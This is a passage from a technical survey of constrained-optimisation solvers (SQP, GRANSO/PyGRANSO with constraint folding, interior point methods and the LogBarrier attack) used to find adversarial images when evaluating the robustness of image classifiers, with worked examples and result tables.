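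The first phase is also sensitive to its step fraction. In short trial runs on the TRADES network, the median distance was 1.68 with α = 0.4 and 2.01 with α = 0.5. Beuzeville and colleagues used 0.3 for that network and 0.9 for the other two. They do not describe a separate set of images for this tuning, which an evaluator would have to repeat for every new defence. A line search would choose the fraction automatically, but they left it out to limit computation.

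It is also unclear whether SQUAT's experiments kept pixel values within their valid range. Its published formulation has no such limits, while FAB enforces them. Most pixels in an MNIST image are black, so a solver without limits could give many of them values below the valid minimum. If the experiments also omitted the limits, SQUAT searched a larger set than FAB did, which may explain some of its advantage. The limits are linear, so they are easy to add to an SQP subproblem.

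The evidence for SQUAT therefore comes from 500 small images and a single architecture, with step sizes tuned to each network. It shows that an SQP-style attack can compete with specialised attacks on a small problem, but not that it is a better choice than ALMA, which was less computationally demanding and stronger on the two defended networks.

### Later attacks with linearised networks

More recent attacks have kept the linearised constraints but dropped the second derivatives. *JMA* (2025) also minimises the change to the input needed to reach a target class. It treats the network as linear and computes the smallest change that would move the output to a given point.

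*Adversarial Perturbations Are Formed by Iteratively Learning Linear Combinations* (Paniagua, Savadikar and Wu, 2025) describes its attack, RisingAttacK, as a form of SQP. The attack makes a network rank K chosen wrong classes in a given order, so K = 1 is an ordinary targeted attack. At each step, it linearises the scores and looks for the smallest change, in ℓ₂ distance, that satisfies the ranking constraints. The Hessian is the identity up to a constant factor, as in SQUAT's first phase.

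With this Hessian and without pixel limits, the smallest change is always a combination of the constraint gradients, so the attack can search for a few coefficients instead of a value for every pixel. On ImageNet photographs with 150,528 input values, an ordinary targeted attack needs only six coefficients. A singular value decomposition, which factors the matrix of constraint gradients, gives the directions to combine. Because this small problem omits the pixel limits, the attack clips the image to the valid range after every step.

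However, the published derivation multiplies both sides of a set of inequalities by a matrix that can have negative entries, and this can change which points satisfy them. The reduced problem as printed is therefore not equivalent to the linearised one, and its solution may violate the ranking constraints even when the linear model is accurate.

RisingAttacK also alternates between two goals. If it has gone too many steps without finding an adversarial image, it minimises the change from its current point to cross the decision boundary quickly. Otherwise, it minimises the distance to the original image.

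The attack was tested on 1,000 ImageNet photographs and four standard networks. The table compares it, for K = 1 and 60 steps, with an earlier attack by the same group that solves a quadratic problem in the network's internal feature space. The distances are averages over successful attacks. (The paper's ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ headings appear to be swapped, since an ℓ₁ distance cannot be smaller than the ℓ₂ distance.)

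| Network | RisingAttacK: success | ℓ₂ distance | Seconds per image | Earlier attack: success | ℓ₂ distance | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 99.9% | 0.61 | 0.6 | 100.0% | 1.44 | 5.3 |
| DenseNet-121 | 100% | 0.70 | 0.8 | 100% | 1.52 | 3.0 |
| ViT-B | 93.9% | 0.44 | 1.3 | 100.0% | 1.57 | 2.6 |
| DEiT-B | 97.9% | 0.33 | 1.3 | 100% | 1.39 | 3.0 |

RisingAttacK ran faster than the earlier method and its changes were less than half as large, so a solver based on linearised constraints is practical for full-size photographs when it avoids the Hessian. But it failed on about 6% of the ViT-B attacks, while the earlier method almost never failed. RisingAttacK's average distance leaves out those failures, which may be the hardest cases.

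The difference was much greater when the attack had to put five classes in order on ViT-B. RisingAttacK succeeded in 57% of cases and the earlier attack in 99.8%. Paniagua and colleagues still rate RisingAttacK higher, because their combined score multiplies the ratio of success rates by the average ratio of perturbation sizes. In a robustness evaluation, missing an adversarial example is a more serious error than finding one with a slightly larger perturbation. All four networks were also undefended, so the experiment does not test whether linearised constraints work as well against a model trained to resist attacks.

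## Sequential quadratic programming for non-smooth objectives

Standard SQP assumes that derivatives change gradually, which isn't true in most attacks. ReLU units, the margin loss, and the ℓ₁ and ℓ∞ distances all have kinks, where the slope jumps. GRANSO is an SQP solver for functions with kinks, and PyGRANSO is its PyTorch version. Liang and colleagues used PyGRANSO to build an attack called PyGRANSO with constraint folding (PWCF), which they introduced in 2022 and extended in 2023.

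### How a kink stops standard SQP

A kink does the most harm when the optimum lies on it, and minimising a distance drives the search towards kinks. The smallest ℓ₁ change usually leaves many pixels unaltered, and |δᵢ| has a kink at zero. In the smallest ℓ∞ change, many pixels usually tie for the largest change, and the maximum has a kink at every tie. The margin loss also has a kink where two wrong classes tie, but it causes less trouble because maximising the loss moves the search away from the kink on either side.

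A function of two variables shows what goes wrong:

f(a, b) = 10|a| + b

Its graph is a steep valley whose floor runs along a = 0 and slopes gently downwards as b decreases. At (0.01, 0) the gradient is (10, 1). With no constraints and the identity matrix as its Hessian, SQP steps along (−10, −1), so it moves ten times as far across the valley as along it. Suppose the line search accepts a step only if f falls by at least 10% of what the slope predicts. Then |a| must shrink by at least 0.91 for every unit that b falls. Since |a| starts at 0.01, b can fall by at most 0.011 in total, however many steps the solver takes, even though f decreases without limit along the valley floor. Exact second derivatives don't help, because they are zero on both sides of the kink.

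Curtis and Overton (2012), in *A Sequential Quadratic Programming Algorithm for Nonconvex, Nonsmooth Constrained Optimization*, warn that basic SQP "will fail in theory and in practice" on such problems. Their method, SQP-GS, computes gradients at random points near the current one and chooses a step that accounts for all of them. In the valley, the sampled gradients include both (10, 1) and (−10, 1), whose shortest weighted average is (0, 1), so the method steps straight down the valley floor. They prove that SQP-GS converges to stationary points with probability one if the functions are smooth almost everywhere and their slopes are locally bounded. The proof requires more random points per step than there are variables, which for a CIFAR-10 image means at least 3,073 gradients of the objective and as many of each constraint.

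### GRANSO

Five years later, *A BFGS-SQP method for nonsmooth, nonconvex, constrained optimization* by Curtis, Mitchell and Overton dropped the sampling to make the method faster, but lost the convergence guarantee as a result. Their solver, GRANSO, estimates curvature with a matrix H, using gradients it already computes. H starts as the identity matrix. After a step s that changes the gradient by y, the BFGS formula updates H so that Hs = y.

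The line search makes these gradients informative. It requires a sufficient decrease in f and also requires the slope along the step to become less steep. In the valley, f is linear up to the kink, so an acceptable step has to cross it. Suppose the first step goes from a = 0.01 to a = −0.005. The gradient changes from (10, 1) to (−10, 1), and BFGS estimates a curvature of about 1,333 across the valley and 1 along it. The next full step moves 0.007 across the valley and 1 along it, which is over 600 times as far along the valley as the first step moved. f does not have the estimated curvature at any point, but the estimate correctly treats the kink as a very sharp bend.

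GRANSO handles constraints with a penalty function,

φ(x) = μf(x) + v(x)

where v is the total constraint violation and μ is the weight on the objective. The penalty is exact: under mild conditions, a constrained local minimum is also a local minimum of φ once μ is small enough. The one-covariate regression attack shows what happens when μ is too large. At its poor local optimum, u = −0.5, J has slope 1.2. With μ = 1, moving further left lowers J faster than it raises the violation, until the slope of J has dropped to 1 at u = −0.8. A search on that side would settle there, outside the budget. With any μ below 1/1.2, or about 0.83, it settles at −0.5.

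The right μ is rarely known in advance, so GRANSO adjusts it with a procedure called steering. At each step it solves

minimise μ∇f(x)ᵀd + Σsᵢ + ½dᵀHd over d and s, subject to c(x) + ∇c(x)ᵀd ≤ s and s ≥ 0

The elastic variables s measure the linearised violation that would remain after the step. If the step removes at least a tenth of the current violation, GRANSO accepts the direction. Otherwise, it solves the problem again with μ = 0 to find how much violation a step could remove. It then lowers μ until the step removes at least a tenth of that amount, or until it reaches a limit on attempts. At u = −0.8 with μ = 1, the subproblem gives a zero step, so steering lowers μ, which it never raises again, and the search returns towards the budget.

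A non-smooth solver also needs a different stopping test. Near the minimum of a smooth function the gradient shrinks towards zero, but the slope of |x| is 1 or −1 however close x is to zero. GRANSO therefore keeps the gradients from its latest points, if those points are close together, and checks whether some weighted average of them is near zero. For |x|, the slopes 1 and −1 average to zero, so the search can stop. In the valley, the shortest weighted average is (0, 1), so the search continues. The test also includes the gradients of any constraints, and it needs no extra gradient computations.

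Curtis and colleagues tested GRANSO on 200 small controller design problems, half of which involved functions with unbounded slopes. On that half, when every solver had only as much time as GRANSO needed, GRANSO found the best solution to 92% of the problems and SQP-GS to 7%. When each solver could run for its full 500 iterations, SQP-GS found the best solution to 78%, but it took 26.6 times as long as GRANSO. SNOPT, an SQP solver for smooth problems, did much worse than either. GRANSO's advantage is speed, so an evaluator with a small problem and plenty of time might prefer SQP-GS, which uses gradient sampling.

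GRANSO was written in MATLAB and required users to derive every gradient by hand, which is impractical for a deep network. *NCVX* (Liang, Mitchell and Sun, 2022) presents PyGRANSO, which computes gradients automatically and can run on a graphics processor. Users supply only the variables, the objective and the constraints. The paper's example of a perceptual attack takes fewer than ten lines, excluding the code for the model, loss and distance.

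### Folding thousands of limits into one

PyGRANSO can in principle solve either form of an attack as written, but Liang and colleagues found that it was often slow or ended at poor solutions. One reason is that GRANSO's subproblem becomes harder with every constraint, and a CIFAR-10 image adds 6,144 of them, a lower and an upper limit for each of its 3,072 values.

Constraint folding replaces a group of inequalities cᵢ(x) ≤ 0 with a single one:

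√(Σ max(cᵢ(x), 0)²) ≤ 0

The left side is zero if every constraint in the group holds and positive otherwise, so the feasible set stays the same. The new constraint has a kink at the edge of that set, which would be a problem for standard SQP but not for PyGRANSO.

Take an image with three pixels, an ℓ∞ budget of 0.04 and a trial image that violates several limits:

| | Original | Trial | Outside the valid range by | Change | Over budget by |
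|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel 1 | 0.97 | 1.03 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| Pixel 2 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Pixel 3 | 0.06 | −0.04 | 0.04 | −0.10 | 0.06 |
| Folded value | | | 0.05 | | 0.07 |

Folding reduces the twelve inequalities to two. The folded value for the pixel range is √(0.03² + 0.04²) = 0.05, which is also the Euclidean distance to the nearest valid image. Its gradient, (0.6, 0, −0.8), points away from the valid range in both pixels that violate it. The folded budget has the value 0.07 and the gradient (0.29, 0.43, −0.86).

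If we ignore the objective, the smallest step that satisfies both linearised constraints is (−0.02, −0.03, 0.06), which leads to (1.01, 0.54, 0.02). All three pixels are now within the budget, but the first is still 0.01 too bright. The next step corrects this and reaches (1.00, 0.54, 0.02), the exact projection of the trial image. In a real attack, the objective and the curvature estimate also influence each step.

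The regression attack shows a drawback of folding. From the clean input u = 0.5, with μ = 1 and H = 1, GRANSO goes straight to the global minimum at u = 1.5 if the limits are separate. A folded limit has zero gradient inside the feasible set, so it does not restrict the first step, which overshoots to u = 1.7. There the violated limit has a slope of 1, so the second step returns to 1.5.

Curtis and Overton had advised against a similar shortcut, which merges all the constraints into their maximum, because the result depends on how the constraints are scaled and discards the gradients of all but the most violated one. PWCF partly avoids these problems by keeping the gradients of all the violated constraints and by folding the pixel range, distance and decision boundary constraints separately, so that each group has similar units. It still loses the gradients of constraints that the search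 is close to violating.

Liang and colleagues support folding with plots of single runs, in which it greatly reduced time and iterations. An earlier version of the work, *Optimization for Robustness Evaluation beyond ℓp Metrics* (Liang, Liang and colleagues, 2022), compared three formulations of an ℓ∞ attack on one CIFAR-10 image. Only the formulation with folding finished within the ten-minute limit.

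### PWCF's other changes

The gradient of the ℓ∞ distance usually involves a single pixel, so a solver that relies on it may correct only a few pixels per iteration. In the three-pixel example, the largest change is −0.10, so the gradient is (0, 0, −1), although the other two pixels have also changed by more than ε. PWCF therefore replaces ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε with a separate limit for each pixel, −ε ≤ x′ᵢ − xᵢ ≤ ε, and folds these limits as in the last column of the table.

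In the min-radius form, the objective is the distance, which PWCF first moves into the constraints. For ℓ∞, it adds a variable t, minimises t and requires every pixel to change by at most t. For ℓ₁, it adds one variable tᵢ per pixel value, minimises their sum and requires |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ tᵢ. On 17 of 18 CIFAR-10 images, the rewritten ℓ₁ problem gave a much smaller radius than the original.

Rewriting the ℓ∞ problem puts the objective and the constraints on different scales. The radius t is typically around 0.03, while a folded constraint combines violations across the whole image. If all 3,072 values are 0.01 outside their limits, the folded violation is 0.55. Steering can lower the weight on the objective but not raise it, so the solver may reduce the violation but hardly reduce t. PWCF therefore minimises t√n, which multiplies the objective by about 55 for a CIFAR-10 image. Without this rescaling,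 the line search on an example image failed after about 25 iterations, at a much larger radius than with it.

The max-loss form can have the opposite problem. Margin loss and cross-entropy can grow without limit, so the solver may keep raising the loss while the image remains outside the budget. PWCF caps the margin loss at 0.01 and cross-entropy at ln K for K classes, or about 2.3 for CIFAR-10, because the model always misclassifies an image whose loss exceeds the cap. Once the loss reaches its cap, its gradient is zero and the solver only has to fix the constraint violation.

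PWCF stops when the folded violation is below 0.01, which would let a single pixel exceed an ℓ∞ budget of 0.03 by a third. Moving that pixel back could restore the correct label if the cap has left a margin of only 0.01. The evaluator should therefore project the final image exactly, where a projection exists, and run the model on it again.

PWCF also saves time on restarts. In the max-loss experiments, it ran 40 iterations from each of ten random starts, then ran the most promising one for up to 400 iterations. This takes at most 800 iterations, compared with 4,000 for ten full runs. PWCF selects the feasible result with the best objective or, if none is feasible, the one with the smallest constraint violation. It can therefore discard a start that makes slow early progress but would have led to the best attack.

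### Robust accuracy against Auto-PGD

Liang and colleagues compared PWCF with Auto-PGD on adversarially trained models. The perturbation budgets on CIFAR-10 were 12 for ℓ₁, 0.5 for ℓ₂ and 0.03 for ℓ∞. On ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, they were 4.7 for ℓ₂ and 0.016 for ℓ∞. The table gives robust accuracy in per cent. In the last column, an image counts as robust only if it withstood both solvers with both losses.

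| Attack | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, margin | PWCF, cross-entropy | PWCF, margin | Auto-PGD, both losses | All four combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ₁ | 0.97 | 0.00 | 17.93 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ₂ | 81.81 | 81.06 | 81.99 | 81.02 | 80.92 | 80.77 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 69.44 | 67.71 | 88.71 | 68.20 | 67.33 | 67.26 |
| ImageNet-100, ℓ₂ | 42.44 | 44.06 | 42.50 | 43.52 | 40.86 | 40.46 |
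| ImageNet-100, ℓ∞ | 46.78 | 47.54 | 73.92 | 47.72 | 45.20 | 45.12 |

With the margin loss, the two solvers perform almost equally well. PWCF leads on the CIFAR-10 ℓ₂ model with 81.02% against 81.06%, a difference of four images if the test set has 10,000. It also leads on the ImageNet-100 ℓ₂ attack but is slightly behind on the other three.

Adding PWCF to Auto-PGD lowers robust accuracy by 0.07 to 0.40 percentage points, except in the ℓ₁ case, where robust accuracy is already zero. Adding a second loss to Auto-PGD usually lowers it more. On the ImageNet-100 ℓ₂ attack, the second loss lowers robust accuracy by 1.58 points, and adding PWCF lowers it by a further 0.40. PWCF took about ten times as long as Auto-PGD with AutoAttack's default five restarts of 100 steps. Liang and colleagues did not run Auto-PGD for as long, so part of PWCF's gain may come from more computation rather than a different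 kind of solver.

PWCF performs badly with cross-entropy under ℓ₁ and ℓ∞ budgets. On CIFAR-10, the attack reduced the ℓ∞ model's accuracy only from 90.81% to 88.71%. Liang and colleagues attribute this to the scale of the gradient. The slope of cross-entropy with respect to the true class's score has size 1 − p, where p is that class's probability. This size rises from 0.001 when p is 0.999 to 0.9 when the loss reaches its cap, a 900-fold increase during a successful run. The constraint violation does not grow with it, so the objective and constraints become badly balanced. The margin loss, by contrast, always has a slope of size 1 with respect to that score. Auto-PGD is less affected because its step length does not depend on the gradient's length.

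Scale cannot be the whole explanation, because cross-entropy works well in both ℓ₂ attacks. Implementation details seem to matter too. The 2022 version capped cross-entropy at 10 and kept pixels in range by clipping them inside the model. On the same CIFAR-10 model and ℓ∞ budget, it reached a robust accuracy of 73.6% with cross-entropy and 72.8% with the margin loss. The 2023 version was about 15 points weaker with cross-entropy but almost 5 points stronger with the margin loss. The margin loss is the better choice for evaluations with PWCF, and a high robust accuracy from cross-entropy is probably a solver failure.

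### Radii and perceptual distances

For the min-radius form, Liang and colleagues compared PWCF with FAB on 88 CIFAR-10 images and a similar number from ImageNet-100.

| Distance | FAB, mean | PWCF, mean | FAB, median | PWCF, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ₁ | 13.92 | 12.02 | 10.50 | 7.29 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ₂ | 1.02 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 0.0298 | 0.0298 | 0.0245 | 0.0252 |
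| ImageNet-100, ℓ₁ | 435.4 | 408.1 | 400.6 | 390.6 |
| ImageNet-100, ℓ₂ | 6.75 | 6.71 | 6.81 | 6.88 |
| ImageNet-100, ℓ∞ | 0.028 | 0.029 | 0.028 | 0.029 |

PWCF has a clear advantage over FAB only for ℓ₁, where its mean radius was 14% smaller on CIFAR-10 and 6% smaller on ImageNet-100. Both differences are more than three times their standard error, while the ℓ₂ differences are smaller than their standard errors. Under ℓ₂ on CIFAR-10, the difference between the two radii had a standard deviation of 0.25 across images, more than ten times its mean, so each solver must have done noticeably better on some images. An evaluator who can run both should keep the smaller radius for each image. PWCF was faster on average in every setting except ℓ∞ on CIFAR-10.

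The best reason to use PWCF is that it handles distances for which PGD has no projection. Liang and colleagues ran it with ℓ₁.₅, ℓ₈ and a perceptual distance. They attacked the full ImageNet-100 validation set of 5,000 images with a perceptual budget of 0.5 and compared PWCF with three attacks designed for the perceptual distance. PPGD linearises the distance and projects, LPA uses a penalty, and Fast-LPA is a quicker version of LPA. In the table, an attack counts as successful only if the final image is within the budget.

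| Attack | Success, cross-entropy | Violations, cross-entropy | Success, margin | Violations, margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PWCF | 93.6% | 0.62% | 100% | 0% |
| LPA | 80.5% | 0% | 97.0% | 0% |
| PPGD | 25.5% | 5.44% | 38.5% | 0% |
| Fast-LPA | 3.54% | 73.8% | 56.8% | 41.6% |

When PWCF solved the min-radius form on 85 of these images, every radius was far below 0.5, so a good solver should succeed on nearly all the test images. PWCF's perfect score therefore does not show how it would perform at a tighter budget. The low scores of PPGD and Fast-LPA are more informative because they show how far a specialised attack can overstate robustness even when adversarial images are plentiful.

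### Different solvers find different perturbations

Two attacks can fool the same model on the same image with changes that look different. Liang and colleagues measured how dense these changes are with the ratio ‖δ‖₁/‖δ‖₂, which equals 1 if only one pixel value changes and √n if all n values change by the same amount. They attacked 500 ImageNet-100 images on an undefended model, where every attack succeeded. ℓ₁ budgets gave sparse changes and ℓ∞ budgets dense ones. PWCF's changes varied more in density than Auto-PGD's for the same distance and loss, and they also depended more on the choice of loss.

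Their explanation is that, at typical budgets, the feasible set often contains large regions of misclassified images, and each solver stops in whichever part it reaches first. In the min-radius form, several different changes can also be equally small, but they all give the same radius, so the radius depends less on the choice of solver.

In *Implications of Solution Patterns on Adversarial Robustness*, a workshop paper from the same project, Liang, Liang and colleagues conclude that an evaluation should combine as many kinds of solver as possible, and that a model trained against one kind of attack may resist only the patterns it has seen. The combined results in the comparison with Auto-PGD support the first conclusion, but the gains were under half a percentage point. The variety of patterns found on an undefended model does not show how many successful attacks a single solver would miss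 on a defended one.

They support the second conclusion with two ImageNet-100 models, one trained with ℓ₂ attacks and one with perceptual attacks. An ℓ₁ attack with a budget of 1,200 reduced the robust accuracy of both to zero. That budget is about three times the mean ℓ₁ radius that PWCF found for the perceptually trained model, so almost any similarly robust model would probably fail. A smaller budget would have been a better test of whether the robustness gained from perceptual training carries over to ℓ₁ attacks.

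### Later tests and current software

More recent tests of the underlying algorithm, from other fields, are less favourable. *Robust upper estimates for topological entropy via nonlinear constrained optimization* (2025), a study of dynamical systems whose constrained problems may be non-smooth, reports that SLSQP clearly beat PyGRANSO in both convergence and speed, although SLSQP was designed for smooth functions. Kinks in a problem are therefore not enough to justify a non-smooth solver, especially if the solver rarely encounters them.

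*Branch-Extended Automatic Differentiation* (2026) modifies PyGRANSO to use a set of gradients from the branches that meet near a kink, instead of a single gradient. In the paper's tests on two small problems, the original solver failed on one before accepting any step. Two problems are too few to rank the methods, but the failure shows that a kink can still stop a solver designed to handle them.

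The software is still under development. The installation notes for sun-umn's *PyGRANSO*, the Minnesota group's code repository, list a maintainer for version 2.0. The current code requires Python 3.10, PyTorch 2.8 and the subproblem solver OSQP 1.0.4, or later versions of each. The notes also cover lower-precision arithmetic and PyTorch's compiler, which can both affect the solver's speed. The robust accuracies and running times above come from the 2022 and 2023 versions, so an evaluator should remeasure the speed before ruling PyGRANSO out.

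Memory can be a limit for large images. In July 2022 the developers' page, GLOVEX's *NCVX Package*, reported 14 gigabytes for a problem with about 15,000 variables, using a version of BFGS that stores only recent steps. A 224 × 224 colour photograph has about ten times as many variables. Liang and colleagues attacked ImageNet photographs on a 40-gigabyte graphics processor, so the requirement must depend heavily on the problem and settings.

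Evaluators who want SQP-GS instead can use *ncOPT* (fabian-sp, 2021), a PyTorch implementation. It computes gradients in batches on a GPU, which is useful because SQP-GS needs many gradients per step. The developers say in the documentation that they have not tested it extensively on large problems. Its largest worked example has 256 variables, while a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072.

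## Interior point methods

An SQP solver identifies the active inequality constraints by solving a quadratic subproblem with inequalities at every step. An interior point method (IPM) replaces the inequalities with a term in the objective that rises without limit at the edge of the feasible set, so each step only requires solving a system of linear equations. However, the theory assumes continuous second derivatives, so the method suits networks with tanh or sigmoid units better than ReLU networks.

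### The logarithmic barrier and the central path

To minimise f(x) subject to cᵢ(x) ≤ 0, an IPM works with the barrier function

B(x, μ) = f(x) − μ Σ ln(−cᵢ(x))

where μ > 0 is the barrier weight (unrelated to the μ in GRANSO's penalty function). As any constraint approaches zero from below, the logarithm term grows without limit, so a search that only accepts decreases in B can't reach the edge. A smaller μ lets the search come closer to it.

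At a minimum of B, the gradient is zero:

∇f(x) + Σ [μ/(−cᵢ(x))] ∇cᵢ(x) = 0

This is the stationarity condition of the original problem with multipliers λᵢ = μ/(−cᵢ). The point is feasible and the multipliers are positive, so the only KKT condition that fails is complementary slackness, because λᵢcᵢ equals −μ instead of zero. This error goes to zero as μ does. The solver therefore minimises B for a large μ, then repeatedly reduces μ and minimises again, starting from the previous solution. These minimisers trace a curve called the central path.

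Forsgren, Gill and Wright prove in *Interior Methods for Nonlinear Optimization* (2002) that the path is smooth near a local solution that satisfies fairly strong regularity conditions, and that its distance from the solution shrinks in proportion to μ. The path starts at the analytic centre, the point that maximises the product of all the −cᵢ, because the objective has no influence when μ is infinite.

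For non-convex problems, these results hold only near a solution. In *Lecture 13 and 14* of an Oxford optimisation course, Cartis warns that the barrier function may have other stationary points that are useless for solving the original problem. The convergence theorem in those lectures guarantees a KKT point, but not necessarily the best one.

### Following the path in the running example

In the one-covariate regression attack, u must lie between −0.5 and 1.5, so the barrier function is

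B(u, μ) = J(u) − μ ln(u + 0.5) − μ ln(1.5 − u)

| Barrier weight μ | Right-hand minimum of B | J there | Estimated multiplier of the upper limit | Left-hand minimum of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.883 | 0.388 | 1.62 | none |
| 0.1 | 1.291 | 0.123 | 0.479 | −0.417 |
| 0.01 | 1.464 | 0.063 | 0.280 | −0.492 |
| 0.001 | 1.496 | 0.055 | 0.252 | −0.499 |

From the clean input, u = 0.5, B slopes down to the right for all these weights. The search reaches u = 1.291 with μ = 0.1, then 1.464 and 1.496 as μ falls. It approaches the global minimum at 1.5, where J is 0.054 and the multiplier is 0.249.

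The result from u = −0.25 depends on the first weight. With μ = 0.1, B slopes down to the left, so a descent search settles near −0.42 and then follows the left-hand minimum to the poor optimum at −0.5 as μ decreases. With μ = 1, B has a single minimum at 0.883, so the search crosses the hump at zero and the path then leads to 1.5. The left-hand minimum exists only for weights below about 0.27, so a large first weight lets the search pass zero before that minimum appears. PGD and SQP with a corrected Hessian both fail from this starting point.

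The method succeeds here partly by luck, because the centre of the feasible set, 0.5, lies on the same side of the hump as the global minimum. At u = 0, J is flat and B has slope −1.33μ, so a path that starts on the right can never cross to the left.

Suppose a programmer lists the upper limit four times. The feasible set stays the same, but the barrier contains four copies of ln(1.5 − u), which moves the analytic centre to −0.1. The slope of B at zero becomes +0.67μ, and the path from the centre ends at −0.5. The centre depends on how the constraints are written as well as on the set they describe, as Forsgren and colleagues point out.

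An image attack can easily have redundant constraints, because the budget and the valid range both limit every pixel. Even after these are merged, the centre may differ from the original image. A nearly black pixel with value 0.01 and a budget of 8/255 can range from 0 to about 0.041, so its centre is 0.021. The strongest attack need not lie on the same side of a hump in the objective as this centre.

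### The primal-dual linear system

Barrier methods were popular in the 1960s and then fell out of use. Critics worried that the Hessian of B becomes nearly singular as μ shrinks, which normally makes linear equations hard to solve accurately. Interest revived after 1984, when Narendra Karmarkar announced a fast method for linear programming that turned out to be closely related to barrier methods. Forsgren and colleagues explain that the near-singularity does little harm in a careful implementation. The main weakness of the classical method is that its first Newton step after each reduction in μ is far too long.

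The running example shows why. At the minimum for μ = 0.1, u is 1.291 and the estimated multiplier of the upper limit is 0.479. If μ drops to 0.01 while u stays the same, the formula μ/(1.5 − u) gives 0.048, but the correct multiplier for μ = 0.01 is 0.280. Because this estimate of the barrier's force is much too low, a Newton step on B moves u to 1.61, outside the feasible set.

Primal-dual methods avoid this by treating the multipliers as separate variables. They compute the step using the old multiplier, 0.479, and reach 1.41, which is still inside the limits and close to the next minimum at 1.464.

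The general derivation is short. Solvers usually write the problem with equality constraints h(x) = 0 and bounds x ≥ 0, turning an inequality c(x) ≤ 0 into c(x) + s = 0 with a slack variable s ≥ 0. Let λ be the multipliers of the equalities and z those of the bounds. The conditions on the central path are

∇f(x) + Aᵀλ − z = 0, h(x) = 0 and xᵢzᵢ = μ for every i

where each row of A is again the gradient of one equality constraint. Newton's method linearises these equations. The last one gives the new bound multipliers in terms of the step d:

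zᵢ⁺ = μ/xᵢ − (zᵢ/xᵢ)dᵢ

Substituting this into the linearised first equation leaves

(H + Σ)d + Aᵀλ⁺ = −∇f(x) + μ/x and Ad = −h(x)

H is the Hessian of the Lagrangian, Σ is a diagonal matrix with entries zᵢ/xᵢ, and μ/x is the vector with entries μ/xᵢ. Removing the barrier terms Σ and μ/x gives the SQP system for equality constraints. When a variable is close to its bound and has a sizeable multiplier, its entry in Σ is large, which keeps the step in that variable short.

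### How Ipopt chooses and accepts a step

Ipopt, the open-source solver that Parker and colleagues used, builds on this system. Wächter and Biegler (2004), in *On the Implementation of an Interior-Point Filter Line-Search Algorithm*, describe the procedure. Leaving out a few refinements, one iteration works as follows:

1. Factorise the matrix of the linear system and count its positive, negative and zero eigenvalues.
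2. If the counts are wrong, add a multiple δ of the identity to H + Σ and try again.
3. Solve for the step, and shorten it if it would use up more than 99% of any variable's distance to its bound. (This fraction moves closer to 100% as μ falls.)
4. Test the new point. If it fails, halve the step and test again.
5. If the step becomes too short, switch to a procedure that reduces the constraint violation.
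6. Once the error in the central-path conditions is at most 10μ, replace μ with 0.2μ or μ^1.5, whichever is smaller.

The last rule means Ipopt solves each barrier problem only roughly. The weight starts at 0.1 and falls to 0.02, 0.0028 and then 0.00015, shrinking by a larger factor each time.

**Negative curvature.** With n variables and m equality constraints, the matrix should have exactly n positive and m negative eigenvalues. If it doesn't, either H + Σ has zero or negative curvature along the linearised constraints, in which case the step may lead uphill, or some constraint gradients are linearly dependent. Ipopt first tries δ = 0.0001 and multiplies it by 100 until the counts are right. In later iterations that need a correction, it starts from a third of the last successful δ and multiplies by 8.

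The running example needs such a correction at the hump, u = 0, where J has curvature −4. By default, Ipopt sets both bound multipliers to 1, which makes Σ equal to 2.67 and the total curvature −1.33. With μ = 0.1, the uncorrected step would go 0.1 to the left, which is uphill on B. Ipopt rejects δ = 0.0001, 0.01 and 1 before accepting 100, and then moves right by only 0.0014. A δ slightly above 1.33 would have allowed a much longer step. Still, the barrier moves the search towards the centre and away from a point where PGD would stay.

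The line search uses a filter like the one in SQP, but pairs constraint violation with B instead of f. A trial point is normally acceptable if it lowers either one. If the current violation is small and the step is predicted to reduce B by a large enough amount, however, the trial point must achieve a sufficient fraction of that reduction. This rule prevents the search from converging to a point that is feasible but far from optimal. Ipopt clears the filter whenever μ changes, because B depends on μ.

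The running example has only simple bounds, so its violation is always zero and the line search checks only B. From u = −0.25 with μ = 0.1, the longest permitted step goes to −0.4975 and raises B from 1.16 to 1.34. Ipopt halves the step, which leads to −0.374, where B is 1.10, and accepts it. The line search works correctly, but the run still ends at the poor optimum.

**Restoring feasibility.** Line 5 uses a form of SQP's feasibility restoration that also penalizes moving far from the current point. If this procedure converges to a point where the violation is still positive, Ipopt reports that the problem is locally infeasible. As with SQP, an adversarial input may still exist elsewhere, so an evaluator shouldn't count the image as robust.

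### Settings that matter for an attack

By default, Ipopt starts with a barrier weight of 0.1 and uses an exact Hessian, according to the documentation of SciML, a collection of scientific software for the Julia language. In the running example, a weight of 0.1 is low enough for the left-hand trap to exist. Repeating a run with a starting weight of 1 or 10 is an easy way to look for a different optimum, and it complements random restarts.

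Using an exact Hessian usually reduces the number of iterations and makes convergence more reliable. However, COIN-OR's *Special Features* page in the Ipopt manual suggests that the L-BFGS approximation may be better when most entries of the Hessian are nonzero. Smooth image classifiers normally have such Hessians because every pixel can interact with every other.

It is difficult to start an IPM from the end point of a PGD run. PGD often ends on the edge of the feasible set, where the barrier is infinite, so the solver has to move the point inwards before it can start. The solver also needs good initial multipliers, which PGD does not supply. COIN-OR advises that reusing an earlier solution helps mainly when the same constraints remain active. Otherwise, it may increase the number of iterations. An evaluator who tests the same image at several perturbation budgets could therefore save few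 iterations by reusing solutions.

### The LogBarrier attack

An early attack applied the barrier to the decision boundary. Finlay, Pooladian and Oberman (2019), in *The LogBarrier Adversarial Attack*, started from the min-radius form and minimised

D(x′ − x) − μ ln(maxᵢ≠ᵧ fᵢ(x′) − f_y(x′))

where D measures the size of the change. The logarithm exists only where the model is wrong, so the attack must start from a misclassified image. It finds one by adding increasingly strong random noise to the original. It then moves towards the original image while the barrier keeps it on the wrong side of the boundary.

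Finlay and colleagues minimised this function by gradient descent because Newton's method would have needed too much computation. The attack therefore has a central path but no primal-dual system. If a step restores the correct label, the attack repeatedly halves the distance back to the previous image until the model misclassifies the image again. After each round of steps, it multiplies μ by 0.75. It enforces pixel limits by clipping, and for ℓ∞ attacks it replaces the largest pixel change with a smooth approximation.

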